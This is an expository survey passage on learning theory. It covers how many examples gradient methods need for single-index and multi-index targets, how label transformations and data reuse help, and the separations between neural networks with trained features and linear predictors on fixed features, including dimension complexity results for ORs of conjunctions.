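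Explicit smoothing isn't necessary. *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (Wei, Damian and Lee, 2026) adds random noise to every step of gradient descent on a fixed training set. The noise is so strong that the weights wander over all directions, and their alignment with u stays near 1/√d throughout the run. When k is odd, the weights spend slightly more time on the side facing u, so their average points toward u. When k is even, they spend equal time on both sides, so the learner averages products of pairs of weights instead.

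The method uses about d^(k/2) examples, with a final stage of ordinary SGD when k is odd. It has to run for a long time, and for k = 3 the length of the run grows faster than d³. Wei and colleagues conjecture that ordinary mini-batch SGD can learn from the same number of examples without added noise, because its gradients are already noisy.

### Transforming the labels

A learner allowed to use the label in other ways can do much better on z³ − 3z. This function exceeds 2 only when z > 2 and is below −2 only when z < −2. The learner can keep only the examples with labels above 2 or below −2, about 4.6% of the total, and average their inputs after flipping the sign of those with negative labels. The expected value of this average is 2.37u. With d = 1,000, the estimate's alignment with u is about 0.45 after 1,000 examples and 0.85 after 10,000.

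The learner has in effect replaced each label y with a new label that is 1 if y > 2, −1 if y < −2 and 0 otherwise. The new target still depends only on z, but its information exponent is 1. Damian and colleagues trace a related method to work by Chen and Meka in 2020. That method also singles out examples with large labels, and it learns any polynomial of a few directions from about d examples.

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) introduced the generative exponent s, the lowest information exponent that transforming the labels can produce. Equivalently, s is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of He_k(z) over examples with the same label is nonzero for some labels. Statistical query learners need about d^(s/2) or d examples, whichever is larger.

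According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), s is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others. An even link function gives z and −z the same label, so no transformation of the label can reveal the sign of z.

Larger values of s require a coincidence in the link function. For z² exp(−z²), a label of 0.27 can come from z² = 2 or z² = 0.41. Given that label, z² is 2 with probability 37% and 0.41 with probability 63%, so its average is 1, the same as without the label. This is true for every label, and the label first gives information about z at order 4.

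*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) calls link functions with s above 2 "extremely fine-tuned". It also shows that when labels are very noisy, s alone does not determine how hard a target is to learn. Some targets with s = 2 remain easy, while on others efficient methods do far worse than the data allow.

For d = 1,000, the rates give these numbers of examples, without constants:

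| Link function | k | s | One-pass SGD | Correlational bound | Statistical query bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| z² | 2 | 2 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | 1 million | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | 1 billion | 1 million | 1 million |

### Transformations hidden in training

Changing the loss can give a neural network the benefit of a label transformation without changes to the labels. While the network's predictions are near zero, the gradient of the absolute loss contains the sign of y instead of y. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of sign(y) · z is −0.44, so the signs have information exponent 1. This is the Gaussian counterpart of the advantage that Joshi and colleagues proved for targets that depend on a few inputs.

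Another way is to take two steps on the same example. Suppose the network has one unit with activation function σ and uses the correlation loss. The first step, with learning rate η, changes the weights to

w′ = w + η y σ′(w · x) x.

The squared length of x is about d, so the unit's input on this example changes from w · x to about w · x + ηd · y σ′(w · x). The gradient of the second step contains σ′ at this new value, which now depends on y. Expanding it in powers of y gives

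y σ′ + ηd · y² σ″σ′ + ½(ηd)² · y³ σ‴(σ′)² + …,

with every derivative of σ evaluated at w · x. For z³ − 3z, the y³ term is the useful one because the average of y³ · z is 324. A fresh example would not have the same effect. Two independent inputs are nearly perpendicular, so a step on one changes the unit's response to the other far less, and the change has no systematic relation to the second label.

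The extra terms matter only if ηd is large enough. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) shows how the number of examples needed depends on the learning rate. With a very small η, using each batch twice needs about d^(k−1) examples, just like one-pass SGD. With a large η, it needs about d^(s−1) or d, whichever is larger. Reuse alone is therefore not enough to beat one-pass SGD. This fits an observation that had puzzled theorists. Full-batch gradient descent with tiny steps reuses all its data at every step, yet the best guarantees for it still depended on the information exponent.

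Tsiolis and colleagues also found a way to transform the labels without reusing examples or changing the loss. For each example, their method updates the second layer with learning rate η and then the first layer. The second-layer update adds a term ηyσ(w · x) to the weight, and the first-layer gradient multiplies this term by y, which produces y². For z³ − 3z, squaring the labels lowers the information exponent from 3 to 2.

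In the earlier calculation, the pull from y is about m² and the pull from y² is about ηm, where η is the learning rate, so the pull from y² is larger when η is larger than m. Each doubling then takes about d/η² examples. For d = 1,000, this is 100,000 examples at η = 0.1 and 1,000 at η = 1. Below η = 0.03, the method gains nothing over ordinary SGD.

For link functions with s of 3 or more, training that uses each batch twice still needs more examples than the statistical query bound of d^(s/2). Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, closed this gap up to logarithmic factors for two-layer networks. Unlike ordinary training, their algorithm replaces the gradient with a more general update that can transform the labels, and it randomly perturbs the weights, which has an effect similar to smoothing. In their experiments with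 the link function z² exp(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², as the bound predicts.

If only q entries of u are nonzero and q is much smaller than √d, a version of the perturbation that uses this sparsity needs only about q^s examples. With s = 4, d = 1,000 and q = 10, that is about 10,000 examples instead of a million.

### Using the whole training set again and again

None of these transformations can lower the exponent of z², because s and k are both 2. One-pass SGD needs about d log d examples for this target because each doubling of the alignment takes about d new ones. Full-batch gradient descent could in principle reuse the same d examples for every doubling.

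Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, found that this fails for z² itself. With the correlation loss, weights of fixed length and very small steps, full-batch gradient descent repeatedly applies the matrix

A = (2/n) Σ yᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ

to the weights, which turns them toward the leading direction of A. The hidden direction u contributes a fixed amount to this matrix. A single example contributes about 2yᵢd/n, and the largest of n labels grows in proportion to log n. If n is much smaller than d log d, the examples with the largest labels overwhelm u, and the final weights have almost no alignment with it.

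Capping z² at a constant removes these outliers. If both the target and the trained unit use the capped function, full-batch gradient descent reaches substantial alignment with on the order of d examples. One-pass SGD still needs about d log d on the same target, at least for step sizes up to about 1/d. The difference is a factor of log d, or about 7 when d = 1,000.

Kovačević and colleagues also analysed full-batch gradient descent with the squared loss and small starting weights, without fixing their length. For the capped target, on the order of d examples and log d steps are enough to recover u exactly, apart from its sign.

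Repeating data can save computing time as well as examples. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network on parities of 6 out of 20 bits with full-batch gradient descent. With a random set of 16,384 inputs, training took 1,500 steps. With all 1,048,576 possible inputs, it took more than 2,000 steps, each requiring 64 times as much computation, so the small set reduced total computation by a factor of about 100. Small sets also sped up mini-batch training on single-index targets, modular addition and other synthetic tasks, including with transformers.

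Hidden label transformations don't explain this result, because both runs used their whole training set at every step, and transforming a label that takes only two values doesn't help. Lower gradient noise can't explain it either, because full-batch gradients have no noise from sampling mini-batches.

Liu and colleagues attribute the speedup to the relative size of the layers. The first layer's gradient is proportional to the second layer's weights, which usually start small. A random set of N examples contains accidental correlations of size about 1/√N, or 0.008 for 16,384 examples, and these make the second layer's weights grow. The correlations cancel exactly over the full set of inputs, so the second layer grows more slowly and the first layer learns more slowly as a result.

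Two experiments support this explanation. Training on a small set with random labels gave a comparable speedup, although random labels contain no information about the parity. Adjusting the starting weights or learning rates of individual layers removed much of the gap. A small training set therefore helps mostly by making up for less suitable layer settings. A model trained on a very small set also predicts poorly on new inputs, so for several tasks the researchers started with a small set and enlarged it during training.

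### Staircases and leaps

With several hidden directions, what a learner has already found can make the rest easier to find. Joshi and colleagues give an example with d inputs that are each +1 or −1, four of which determine the label:

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

Among single inputs, only x₁ correlates with the label, so a learner can find x₁ by testing each input separately. It can then find x₂ by testing the product x₁xⱼ for every other input j, since only x₁x₂ correlates with the label. Two more rounds reveal x₃ and x₄. Theorists call such targets staircases. With 1,000 inputs, this search takes about 4,000 tests, compared with 41 billion possible sets of four inputs.

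The leap of a target is the largest number of new inputs that the learner has to find at once. It is 1 for the staircase and 3 for the sum of four triple products discussed earlier. Correlational learners need on the order of d^leap queries.

The staircase takes few queries to learn because the learner can choose them one round at a time. A learner that must choose all its queries in advance, which roughly corresponds to a single gradient step, needs about d⁴ correlational queries for the same target. With the absolute loss, that learner needs only about d queries.

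Joshi and colleagues checked that these counts describe the training of very wide two-layer networks with one-pass SGD. The networks learned targets of leap 1 in on the order of d steps. For targets with a larger leap, they reached a saddle point, where they had learned only part of the target, and needed far more than d steps to leave it.

For Gaussian inputs, the leap counts directions instead of inputs and uses the order of the Hermite polynomials. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz introduced this version in 2023. They proved that in some settings one-pass SGD needs about d^(leap−1) examples. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the input's components along three hidden directions, the rule gives the following rates:

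| Target | Order of discovery | Leap | Examples for one-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | one direction at a time | 1 | about d |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ | z₁, then z₂ and z₃ together | 2 | about d, with logarithms |
| z₁z₂z₃ | all three together | 3 | about d² |

Barzilai and Shamir proved a matching lower bound for standard SGD on targets that are products of p bounded functions, one for each of p directions, where each function averages to zero over its input. Even deep networks need about d^(p−1) examples for these targets, provided their first layer is much narrower than d and rare examples don't dominate the gradients.

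Transforming the labels can reduce the leap too. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) defines an exponent, the generative leap, that accounts for this by treating every direction already found as part of the label. If the generative leap is ℓ, an efficient algorithm can find the directions from about d^(ℓ/2) examples, or d if that is larger, without knowing the link function in advance. It extracts them in groups, one after another, from large matrices built from the data. Methods that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, which theorists often use as a model of efficient algorithms, also need about this many examples.

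The generative leap is at most 2 for polynomials and for ReLU networks with a small number of hidden directions, so about d examples are enough to find the directions. For example, if y = z₁z₂z₃z₄, then y² correlates with each zᵢ² − 1, so the generative leap is 2. If the label is only the sign of this product, it takes two values, and transforming it gives no new correlations. The generative leap is then 4, and for d = 1,000 the number of examples needed rises from about a thousand to about a million.

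An efficient algorithm may be very different from what engineers run, so several groups have asked whether neural networks can match it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, proved that a two-layer network can learn a broad class of polynomials of several directions from little more than d examples, in about d² time. Early in training, each hidden unit behaves almost independently, and every step multiplies its weights by a matrix that depends on the data. This matrix stretches the relevant directions most (they have the largest eigenvalues), so the weights grow fastest along them.

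The first layer has to train long enough to suppress the noise but stop before the network loses all but the strongest direction. Suppose two relevant directions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.8, and no irrelevant direction has an eigenvalue above 0.4. After 10 steps, the second relevant direction has shrunk to 11% of the first, and each irrelevant one to 0.01% or less. After 50 steps, the second relevant direction is down to 0.001%, and all the units point the same way.

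Unlike ordinary training, the procedure in the proof fits the first layer before the second, uses this chosen stopping time, and uses activations that are flat at zero. The proof also excludes targets whose directions become visible only one group at a time, even after label transformations, and Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend the result to them. They contrast their work with a 2026 paper by Montanari and Wang, which studies standard gradient descent on both layers. Montanari and Wang found the exact number of examples, proportional to d, at which the network starts to pick up a direction that requires order 2, but they did not prove that the network goes on to find every direction or learn the target.

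Even small targets can combine both kinds of difficulty. When the target is a sum of two ReLUs with directions u₁ and u₂, the average of y · x points along u₁ + u₂, so a network finds that direction easily. The difference, u₁ − u₂, appears only at order 2. The hidden units tend to turn toward u₁ + u₂ first and must then separate. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) describes its target as one of leap 2 that contains a subspace of leap 1, and notes that earlier analyses do not fully describe how standard gradient-based training learns it.

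## What do trained features gain over fixed ones?

The networks in the previous section succeed because their first-layer weights turn toward the relevant directions. To measure how much this helps, theorists compare these networks with methods whose features are fixed before training. Such a method maps each input x to a list of d numbers φ(x) and learns only the weights w of a linear predictor, which outputs the sign of w · φ(x).

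For example, a designer could turn 50 input bits, written as +1 and −1, into a constant, the bits themselves and the products of all pairs, which makes 1,276 features. A linear predictor on these features can represent any parity of two bits by putting all its weight on one product. Finding the weights is easy because the usual losses are convex in the weights and so have no bad local minima. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of features, which is the VC dimension of linear predictors on those features. But the number of features can become very large. Including all products of up to ten bits takes 13 billion features.

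### Very wide networks

Some neural networks behave almost exactly like linear predictors on fixed features. Take a two-layer network with N units and output

f_w(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x),

where each aᵢ is +1 or −1 and each wᵢ · x starts out with a typical size of 1. About half the units are active on a given input. To raise the output by 1, it is enough for every active unit to change its wᵢ · x by 2/√N in the right direction. With a million units that is 0.002, and only about one unit in 600 starts close enough to zero for such a change to switch it on or off. The output is therefore nearly linear in the change of the weights:

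f_w(x) ≈ f_{w₀}(x) + (w − w₀) · g(x),

where w₀ is the list of starting weights and g(x) is the gradient of the output at w₀. Training the network amounts to fitting a linear predictor on the features g(x), one for each weight, and the random starting weights fix these features. The corresponding method is known as the neural tangent kernel. As Karchmer and Malach (2025) explain in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, many proofs that gradient descent succeeds on very wide networks rest on this near-linearity.

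Such proofs cannot show an advantage over fixed features. How far the first layer moves from its starting point depends on the scale of the weights as well as the width, and other scalings let it move far.

### Dimension complexity

The dimension complexity of a class of functions is the smallest d for which one fixed feature map φ with d outputs lets a linear predictor represent every function in the class without error. The weights can depend on the function, but φ is the same for all of them.

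Half-spaces on n bits need only n + 1 features, the bits and a constant. No class needs more features than it has functions or than there are inputs. The first limit holds because φ could list the value of every function in the class. Parities on n bits come near these limits, since their dimension complexity grows exponentially with n, although their VC dimension is only n.

Lower bounds on dimension complexity usually come from an equivalent definition that uses a table. The table has a row for each function, a column for each input, and the function's value, +1 or −1, in each cell. If d features are enough, the scores w · φ(x) form another table with the same signs and rank at most d. The smallest rank of any table with these signs is called the sign rank, and it equals the dimension complexity.

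### A gain on one input distribution

Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that a trained network can learn parities that fixed features cannot learn efficiently. Each input is a string of bits that are +1 or −1, and its label is the product of k hidden bits, where k is odd. Half the examples have uniformly random inputs. In the other half, the k hidden bits all take the same value and the remaining bits are random.

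The second half reveals the subset. Its hidden bits are all 1 or all −1, and because k is odd, their product has the same value, so the label always equals each hidden bit. Over the whole data source, each hidden bit has a correlation of ½ with the label, while every other bit has a correlation of 0. For a parity of 9 out of 100 bits, about 320 examples are enough to measure all 100 correlations to within 0.25, with 99% probability.

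A gradient step on the first layer measures the same correlations, so it increases the weights on the hidden bits. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that some units are already good enough after this one step. They depend on the input mainly through s, the sum of the hidden bits, and s determines the parity. For three hidden bits, s can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, with labels −1, 1, −1 and 1. The output layer can reproduce these labels with

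−1 + ReLU(s + 3) − 2 ReLU(s + 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 1).

In general it takes k ReLUs and a constant, however many irrelevant bits there are.

Fixed features cannot adapt to the hidden subset. On the uniformly random inputs, the counting argument that limits statistical queries also limits them, because the parities behave like perpendicular axes of length 1. The linear combinations of N features form a space of at most N dimensions, so the squared lengths of all the parities' projections onto that space add up to at most N. There are 1.9 trillion parities of 9 out of 100 bits, so a million features can explain on average less than one part in a million of a parity's variance. For nearly every subset, the squared error on these inputs is therefore about the same as for a predictor that always answers 0. The same features can predict the label on the other half of the data, where every hidden bit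 equals it. A predictor that copies a hidden bit is right 75% of the time overall, but doing much better takes an enormous number of features.

Kernel methods can use infinitely many features because they work only with the products φ(x) · φ(x′) between inputs. They limit the length of w instead of the number of features, and a similar counting argument applies. If φ(x) has length at most 1 and w has length at most B, the typical correlation with a random parity is at most B divided by the square root of the number of parities. A correlation of ½ on the uniform half would need a B of about 700,000, and standard guarantees require a number of examples proportional to B², or hundreds of billions.

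The network's guarantee in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) also has limits. The proof assumes exact averages over the data source and a penalty on large weights. It allows k to grow no faster than about the tenth root of n, and it guarantees a small error but not an arbitrarily small one.

Malach and colleagues also proved that under certain conditions, gradient descent can reach a small error only if a related tangent kernel does at least slightly better than guessing. If the network outputs 0 for every input before training and the loss is squared, the first gradient is minus the average of y · g(x), where g(x) is the vector of the tangent kernel's features. If this average is not negligible, a linear predictor that uses it as weights correlates with the label. If it is negligible, the gradient gives no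 useful direction for changing the network's weights. The parity example fits this pattern because its tangent features already contain some of the signal in single bits. Malach and colleagues showed that without such conditions, gradient descent can succeed even where no kernel method beats guessing.

Similar counts apply to the single-index targets of the previous section. With 1,000 Gaussian input variables and a cubic link function, fixed features have to cover most of a space with 167 million dimensions, while a network needs to find only one direction.

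### Better predictions from the same data

In all these examples the theorist chooses the input distribution, and in the parity example that choice makes the inputs reveal the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, showed that networks can beat kernel methods "distribution-freely". Without any assumption about the inputs, SGD on a three-layer residual network, whose layers add their outputs to those of earlier layers, can learn a class of functions that includes smaller networks of the same kind with smooth activations.

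Allen-Zhu and Li compare errors at equal numbers of examples, which makes their claim different from the one about dimension complexity. They show that for some simple functions in the class, the network's error is much smaller than that of any kernel method. The network's guarantee covers every input distribution, while an unfavourable case is enough to show that kernels do worse. Allen-Zhu and Li don't establish that an efficient network can learn a class for which every polynomial-size list of features fails.

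### Success under every distribution

A distribution-free learner doesn't know the input distribution and cannot count on inputs that reveal the subset. For statistical query learners, not knowing the distribution can by itself greatly increase the resources needed. *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (Feldman, 2016) studies points in a plane with arithmetic modulo a prime p, labelled by whether they lie on a hidden line. A learner that must handle every unknown distribution needs resources that grow at least as fast as p^(1/4), but a learner that knows the distribution in advance needs few resources, whatever the distribution is.

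Karchmer and Malach found that distribution-free learning by gradient descent also restricts the class of targets. They consider mini-batch SGD with T steps, p weights and gradient precision ρ, with batches large enough that SGD has only the power of statistical queries. Suppose SGD reaches a squared loss of at most 0.1 for every target in a class and every input distribution. Then for any prior over the targets, there is a way to draw random features, polynomially many in Tp/ρ², such that linear predictors on them approximate most targets well under every input distribution.

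In this setting, the SQ dimension of the class is at most on the order of Tp/ρ² under every distribution. The proof then uses the targets themselves as random features. Let f be the unknown target. Draw a function g from the prior and look at one labelled example. If g gives the right label, keep g, and otherwise use −g. If the correlation between f and g is c, this procedure is right on a new input with probability

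½ + c²/2.

It therefore beats guessing whenever c is not zero, whether positive or negative.

A short count shows why a small SQ dimension makes such correlations common. If the SQ dimension is 9, any ten functions in the class include a pair with a correlation above 0.1. Ten functions form 45 pairs, so two functions drawn at random have a correlation that large with probability at least 1/45. For 50-bit parities, by contrast, two random functions are uncorrelated unless they are the same, which happens once in 10^15 draws. (Karchmer and Malach's own proof takes a different route, through communication complexity.)

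Boosting then combines many weak features into an accurate predictor. It reweights the data, which effectively changes the input distribution, so the argument requires a learner that succeeds under every distribution. If the SQ dimension were small only for uniform inputs, there might be no useful features for the reweighted data.

The number of features is polynomial in the SQ dimension, but the exponent is about 24. For a million weights, 10,000 steps and a precision of 1/256, the bound on the number of features has about 400 digits. Karchmer and Malach interpret the theorem as a limit on distribution-free gradient descent, and it gives no practical way to replace a network. The limit on precision is essential, because with finer gradients some networks can learn parities by simulating Gaussian elimination, while polynomially many random features cannot approximate most parities.

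### The open problem

The theorem leaves out some of the targets and allows small errors, but dimension complexity permits neither. In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026), Feldman, Kamath and Srebro asked whether distribution-free SQ learning implies low dimension complexity, and whether a linear model can learn anything that gradient descent on a "benign" neural network learns under every input distribution.

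Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, give both questions as formulas. In each case the learner must reach an expected error of at most ε, with ε below ¼, for every target and every distribution. The conjectured bounds, for some constant C, are

- dimension complexity ≤ C · m/τ² for a learner that makes m queries with tolerance τ;
- dimension complexity ≤ C · T · S for SGD that trains a fully connected ReLU network with S weights for T steps.

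The right-hand sides are rough measures of the learner's work. The word "benign" excludes networks whose starting weights encode a program.

Half-spaces are easy for both fixed features and statistical queries, and parities are hard for both. Since these are the best-known classes, there was some reason to expect that fixed features could learn whatever statistical queries can. A counterexample would have to be hard for fixed features but easy for statistical queries.

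### An OR of conjunctions

In September 2026, Patel answered no to the SQ question with a counterexample. It uses n = m³ bits, divided into m known blocks of m² bits. With m = 10, for example, there are 1,000 bits in ten blocks of 100. A target has one conjunction per block, which may require some of the block's bits to be 1 and others to be 0. The label is positive if at least one of the m conjunctions is true.

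Patel's learner makes about 2^(n^(2/9)) queries with a tolerance of about 2^(−n^(2/9)), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponents, while the dimension complexity is at least 2^(c·n^(1/3)) for large n, where c is an unknown positive constant.

The lower bound comes from a theorem about sign rank that Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov published in 2010. Their table has a row for every choice of positions in the m blocks. A cell is positive if, in every block, the input has a 1 in at least one of the chosen positions. Reversing every sign leaves the sign rank unchanged, and a cell is then positive if all the chosen positions in some block hold 0. Each row of the reversed table is therefore an OR of conjunctions. The sign rank is at least 2^(Ω(m)), so the dimension complexity is too.

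To learn the class, Patel starts with a learner that does only slightly better than chance. Suppose that half the labels are positive and m = 10. At least one of the ten conjunctions must account for a tenth of the positive examples, so it is true on at least 5% of all inputs. If a rule predicts a positive label exactly when this conjunction is true, it is right on all the negative examples, because every conjunction is false there, and on at least 5% of the data besides. It is thus right at least 55% of the time. (If the labels are unbalanced, a constant answer may already be better than chance.)

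The learner doesn't know which block holds the useful conjunction, so it tries all ten and keeps the best result. Within a block, many labels look wrong, because the other nine conjunctions make many examples positive regardless of what this block contains. The task therefore calls for agnostic learning, in which the learner assumes nothing about the labels and must come within a small margin of the best rule in the class. With a margin of 0.01/m, or 0.001 here, the learner still finds a rule that is right 54.9% of the time. A statistical-query version of boosting then raises the accuracy to 99%.

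### Faster learning of conjunctions

Patel's learner spends nearly all its running time agnostically learning one conjunction on N = m² bits. The best published method used to take about 2^(√N) time. Since √N = m, the learner would have needed about 2^m steps with that method, which is not clearly below the lower bound on the number of features. The separation became possible when Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications*, reduced the exponent from √N to about N^(1/3).

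They describe their method for disjunctions, which are ORs of bits, and conjunctions follow by negating everything. The older method fits a polynomial to the labels. To approximate a disjunction on every input, a polynomial needs a degree of about √N, and N^(√N) is roughly the number of its terms. On inputs with at most r ones, a degree of about √r is enough. The difficulty is therefore the inputs with more than r ones, which leave two possibilities:

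- The best disjunction is true on nearly all of them. The learner can answer 1 on these inputs and fit a polynomial to the rest.
- The best disjunction is false on a fair share of them. The learner guesses one such input. Every bit that is 1 in it must be absent from the disjunction, so the learner can discard more than r bits and start again.

It can discard bits in this way at most N/r times. If each guess is right with constant probability, the chance that all are right is exponentially small in N/r, so the learner repeats the whole procedure until one attempt succeeds. The exponents √r and N/r are equal when r = N^(2/3). For a block of a million bits, r is 10,000 and both exponents are about 100, compared with 1,000 for the older method.

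Because a statistical query (SQ) learner cannot pick out a single input, Diakonikolas and colleagues' SQ version guesses about individual bits, choosing among those that equal 1 in more than about r/N of the inputs. If none of these bits belongs to the disjunction, the learner removes them all. If one does, a correct guess determines the label of every input where that bit is 1. Learners limited to correlational queries cannot match this speed and need an exponent of about √N.

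Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025), in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, reached the same exponent for conjunctions. They also note that boosting turns a learner for conjunctions into a learner for general ORs of conjunctions, which takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) time when the conjunctions can use any of the n bits. In Patel's class, each conjunction uses bits from a single block of n^(2/3), so the exponent falls to (n^(2/3))^(1/3) = n^(2/9).

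Neither the number of queries nor the dimension complexity is polynomial in n, so Patel adds irrelevant bits to the inputs until only about (log n)^(9/2) of the n bits matter. The number of queries then becomes polynomial in n, and the dimension complexity becomes roughly n^(√log n), which eventually exceeds every polynomial, but slowly. Ignoring constants, it is about n^4.5 when n is one million.

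### Training a network on the same class

Patel's learner is not a neural network, and statistical queries correspond only approximately to SGD. Barzilai (October 2026) proved in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* that gradient-based training of a two-layer ReLU network also learns the class under every distribution.

The network has m groups of hidden units, one for each block. A unit receives the m² bits of its block together with their negations, 2m² inputs in all, of which exactly m² equal 1. Training has two stages:

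1. The hidden layer takes a single step of sign SGD with step size 1, which leaves a weight unchanged only if its gradient is exactly zero. While computing this gradient, the algorithm adds separate Gaussian noise to every unit's bias for every example in the batch.
2. The hidden layer stays fixed, and SGD with one new example per step trains the output weights under the logistic loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no labels. This problem is convex.

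The sign step makes some units count possible violations of a conjunction. Suppose the conjunction is "bit 1 is 1 and bit 3 is 0" in a block of four bits. Suppose also that a unit has a positive output weight, and the noise happens to make it active on only two examples in the batch, whose blocks are 1100 and 1001. Both satisfy the conjunction. The step adds 1 to the weight of each input that equals 1 in at least one of these examples. This changes the weights of all eight inputs except "not bit 1" and "bit 3", which are the two ways to violate the conjunction.

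On a new input, the weights that grew contribute 4 minus the number of violations. The sum is 4 for 1101 and 2 for 0110, which violates both requirements. Apart from the small random starting weights, the unit's response now depends only on the number of violations. The noise affects only which examples shape the unit, and the algorithm removes it afterwards.

Larger blocks need more examples. The set of variables that never equal 1 in the chosen examples always contains those that can violate the conjunction, but it may also contain harmless ones. Barzilai proved that, for every input distribution, some choice of about 2m²/r examples from the batch leaves at most r of the set's variables active on nearly all inputs that satisfy the conjunction. Units with different biases together form a function that switches off when more than r variables in the set are active. At or below r, combinations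 of the small random starting weights give a polynomial of degree about √r that separates zero violations from one or more. With r = m^(4/3), the choice of examples and the polynomial each contribute an exponent of about m^(2/3), the same balance as in the agnostic learner.

A unit's noise rarely selects the right examples, so the network needs an enormous number of units. In effect, it tests all the agnostic learner's guesses in parallel, one per unit. The output layer then sums approximations of the m conjunctions, doubles the sum and subtracts 1, so the output is about −1 if no conjunction is true and at least about 1 otherwise.

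### How strong is the separation?

Barzilai's network learns the class in total time at most exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))), while the dimension complexity is at least 2^(Ω(m)). In terms of a time budget R, the network can learn a class within time R that needs at least R^(Ω((log R)^(1/3))) fixed features. The gap is quasi-polynomial, like Patel's. For R = 10^12, the cube root of log R is only about 3, so the exponent is about 3 times an unknown constant.

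The theorem applies only to networks too large to be practical. Its formula for the number of units per block contains a constant that Barzilai sets as large as needed, and one step of the proof requires it to be at least 960. At that value, even the smallest case, with eight input bits and an allowed error of 10%, needs so many units that the number itself has about 5.5 billion digits. A lookup table for the same case would need only 256 entries.

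The block structure gives the network information about the target, but this does not explain its advantage over fixed features. The lower bound covers every feature map, including those designed with knowledge of the blocks. However, the theorem covers a network whose wiring suits the class, and a fully connected network would have to learn the blocks.

The training procedure departs further from common practice. The noise has to make the right units active on the right examples, and the sign step has to distinguish tiny gradients from exactly zero ones. Ordinary SGD would barely change weights with such small gradients. Barzilai considers the COLT question settled for natural gradient-based methods, but leaves open whether ordinary SGD without added noise can achieve a comparable separation.

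Two partial results from VALG, an AI system for research in learning theory, show restrictions under which ordinary SGD gains little or nothing over fixed features. One concerns two-layer ReLU networks without biases and odd targets, whose label flips when every input bit changes sign. If such a network f is right on both x and −x, then f(x) − f(−x) has the correct sign on x. This difference is linear in x because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. VALG proved that if SGD learns an odd class to an expected error below 1/(2(n + 1)) under every distribution, then every target in the class is a half-space, so n fixed features are enough.

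The other result covers deeper networks without biases, when training changes the weights too little to switch any hidden unit on or off. For a network with S weights and L layers, at most S^L random features are then enough to reach nearly the same error. This number is polynomial in S if L is fixed. Barzilai's construction avoids this limit because its single step changes the hidden weights enough to create new features.

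### Most functions or all of them?

Karchmer and Malach's theorem replaces distribution-free learners with polynomially many random features, which might seem to contradict these separations. Their statement about SGD does not cover Barzilai's training, because rounding at the precision the statement requires would erase the tiny gradients in the sign step. But they also proved that a small SQ dimension is enough for the same conclusion. Patel's learner implies that the SQ dimension of the class is at most about 2^(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so this version of the theorem applies to the class that separates networks from fixed features.

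The two results are compatible because they make different demands of the features:

| | Dimension complexity | Karchmer and Malach's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Which targets? | every target in the class | most targets, under a prior chosen first |
| Which features? | one fixed list for all targets | a random list, drawn in a way that may depend on the prior |
| Which errors? | none on any input | a small fraction, under each input distribution |
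| What may the weights depend on? | the target | the target and the input distribution |
| How many features for Patel's class? | at least 2^(Ω(m)) | about 2^(m^(2/3)), up to logarithms in the exponent |

Karchmer and Malach fix the prior before choosing how to draw the features, so the features can favour the targets that the prior makes likely. They must still choose the features before they know the target or the input distribution. Dimension complexity allows no prior, and a list of features fails if it misses even one target on one input.

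The separation theorems therefore make an uneven comparison, because the network may make errors on a fraction ε of new examples while the linear predictor must be right on every input. If the linear predictor may also make a small fraction of errors and fail on a few target functions, the number of random features it needs is at most a very high-degree polynomial in the resources Patel's learner uses. Allowing errors can greatly reduce the number of features needed. Karchmer and Malach exhibit a class on n bits whose dimension complexity is at least 2^(Ω(n^(1/4))), while the number of random features needed to approximate most of its functions does not grow with n.

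## Which training data make a hard problem easy?

Karchmer and Malach's theorem implies a learner that must work for every input distribution gains little over random features on most targets. Choosing the inputs can bring much larger gains. For example, ordinary SGD fails to learn parities on uniformly random bits, but the same parities can be easy to learn on other inputs.

### Biased bits

Suppose each of 50 independent input bits is +1 with probability 75% and −1 otherwise, so its mean is 0.5. The label y is the product of five hidden bits. A learner can measure how bit i correlates with the label by averaging xᵢ · y. If bit i is one of the five, it cancels with its copy in y, leaving a product of four bits that averages 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. If bit i is irrelevant, the product contains six different bits and averages 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. On uniform inputs, both averages are zero.

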